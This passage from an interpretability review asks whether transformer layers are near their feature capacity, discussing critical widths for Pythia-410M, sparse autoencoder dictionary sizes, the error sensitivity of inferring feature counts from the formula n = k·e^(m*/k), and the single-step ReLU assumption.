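If layers are close to capacity, the formula can predict the number of features from the width and p, which suggests how large an autoencoder's dictionary should be. Some interpretability researchers assume by default that layers are close to capacity. Others argue, in informal discussion, that a layer may have room for far more features than are useful. Neither side has offered direct evidence.

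The critical widths for Pythia-410M are only 4% to 16% above the actual width, but this near match may be a coincidence of settings and so may not support the first view. At layer 12, 87% of the dictionary counts as features, so n depends heavily on the choice of 32 latents per dimension, and k depends on the penalty. Researchers who train autoencoders with different dictionary sizes report that many sizes work, and that longer dictionaries split features that shorter ones merge. The better performance of wider models doesn't support the first view either. Crosstalk keeps falling above the critical width, so a layer already wider than that would still gain from more width.

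Guo and colleagues suggest working backwards, using the position of the transition to measure how many features natural language has. Solving the formula for n gives

n = k · e^(m*/k)

which is very sensitive to error. With the layer 12 numbers, a critical width 10% larger implies 63% more features. If the true prefactor is 1.3 instead of 1, the same critical width implies about 9,300 features instead of 28,665. The method would need an accurate constant and an accurate k, and neither is available for a language model.

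### Correlated features and later layers

Real features do not fire independently, and splitting can add to the dependence, because an autoencoder can divide one feature into several latents that often fire together. Bereska and colleagues propose counting only the latents that separate consistently as the dictionary grows, but they have not done this. No correction is available for the width itself, because the toy-model results cover only interchangeable features. Guo and colleagues leave tests with sparse autoencoders in language models to future work.

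The formula also assumes a single ReLU step that reconstructs every feature. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to any given accuracy, which would let a layer hold more usable features than the formula allows. A stack of layers might also remove interference in stages, as iterative decoders do. However, computing new features takes more width than storing them, which would lower capacity. A single step is arguably a reasonable model of how one feed-forward block reads its input, since each block applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Sarkar and Deka state that they have not proved their bound for many layers and rely on the distillation fit instead. The fitted slope of 8.97 includes the effect of whatever the other layers do with a lost feature, so the fit would be equally good if the single-step assumption were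 wrong by a constant factor.
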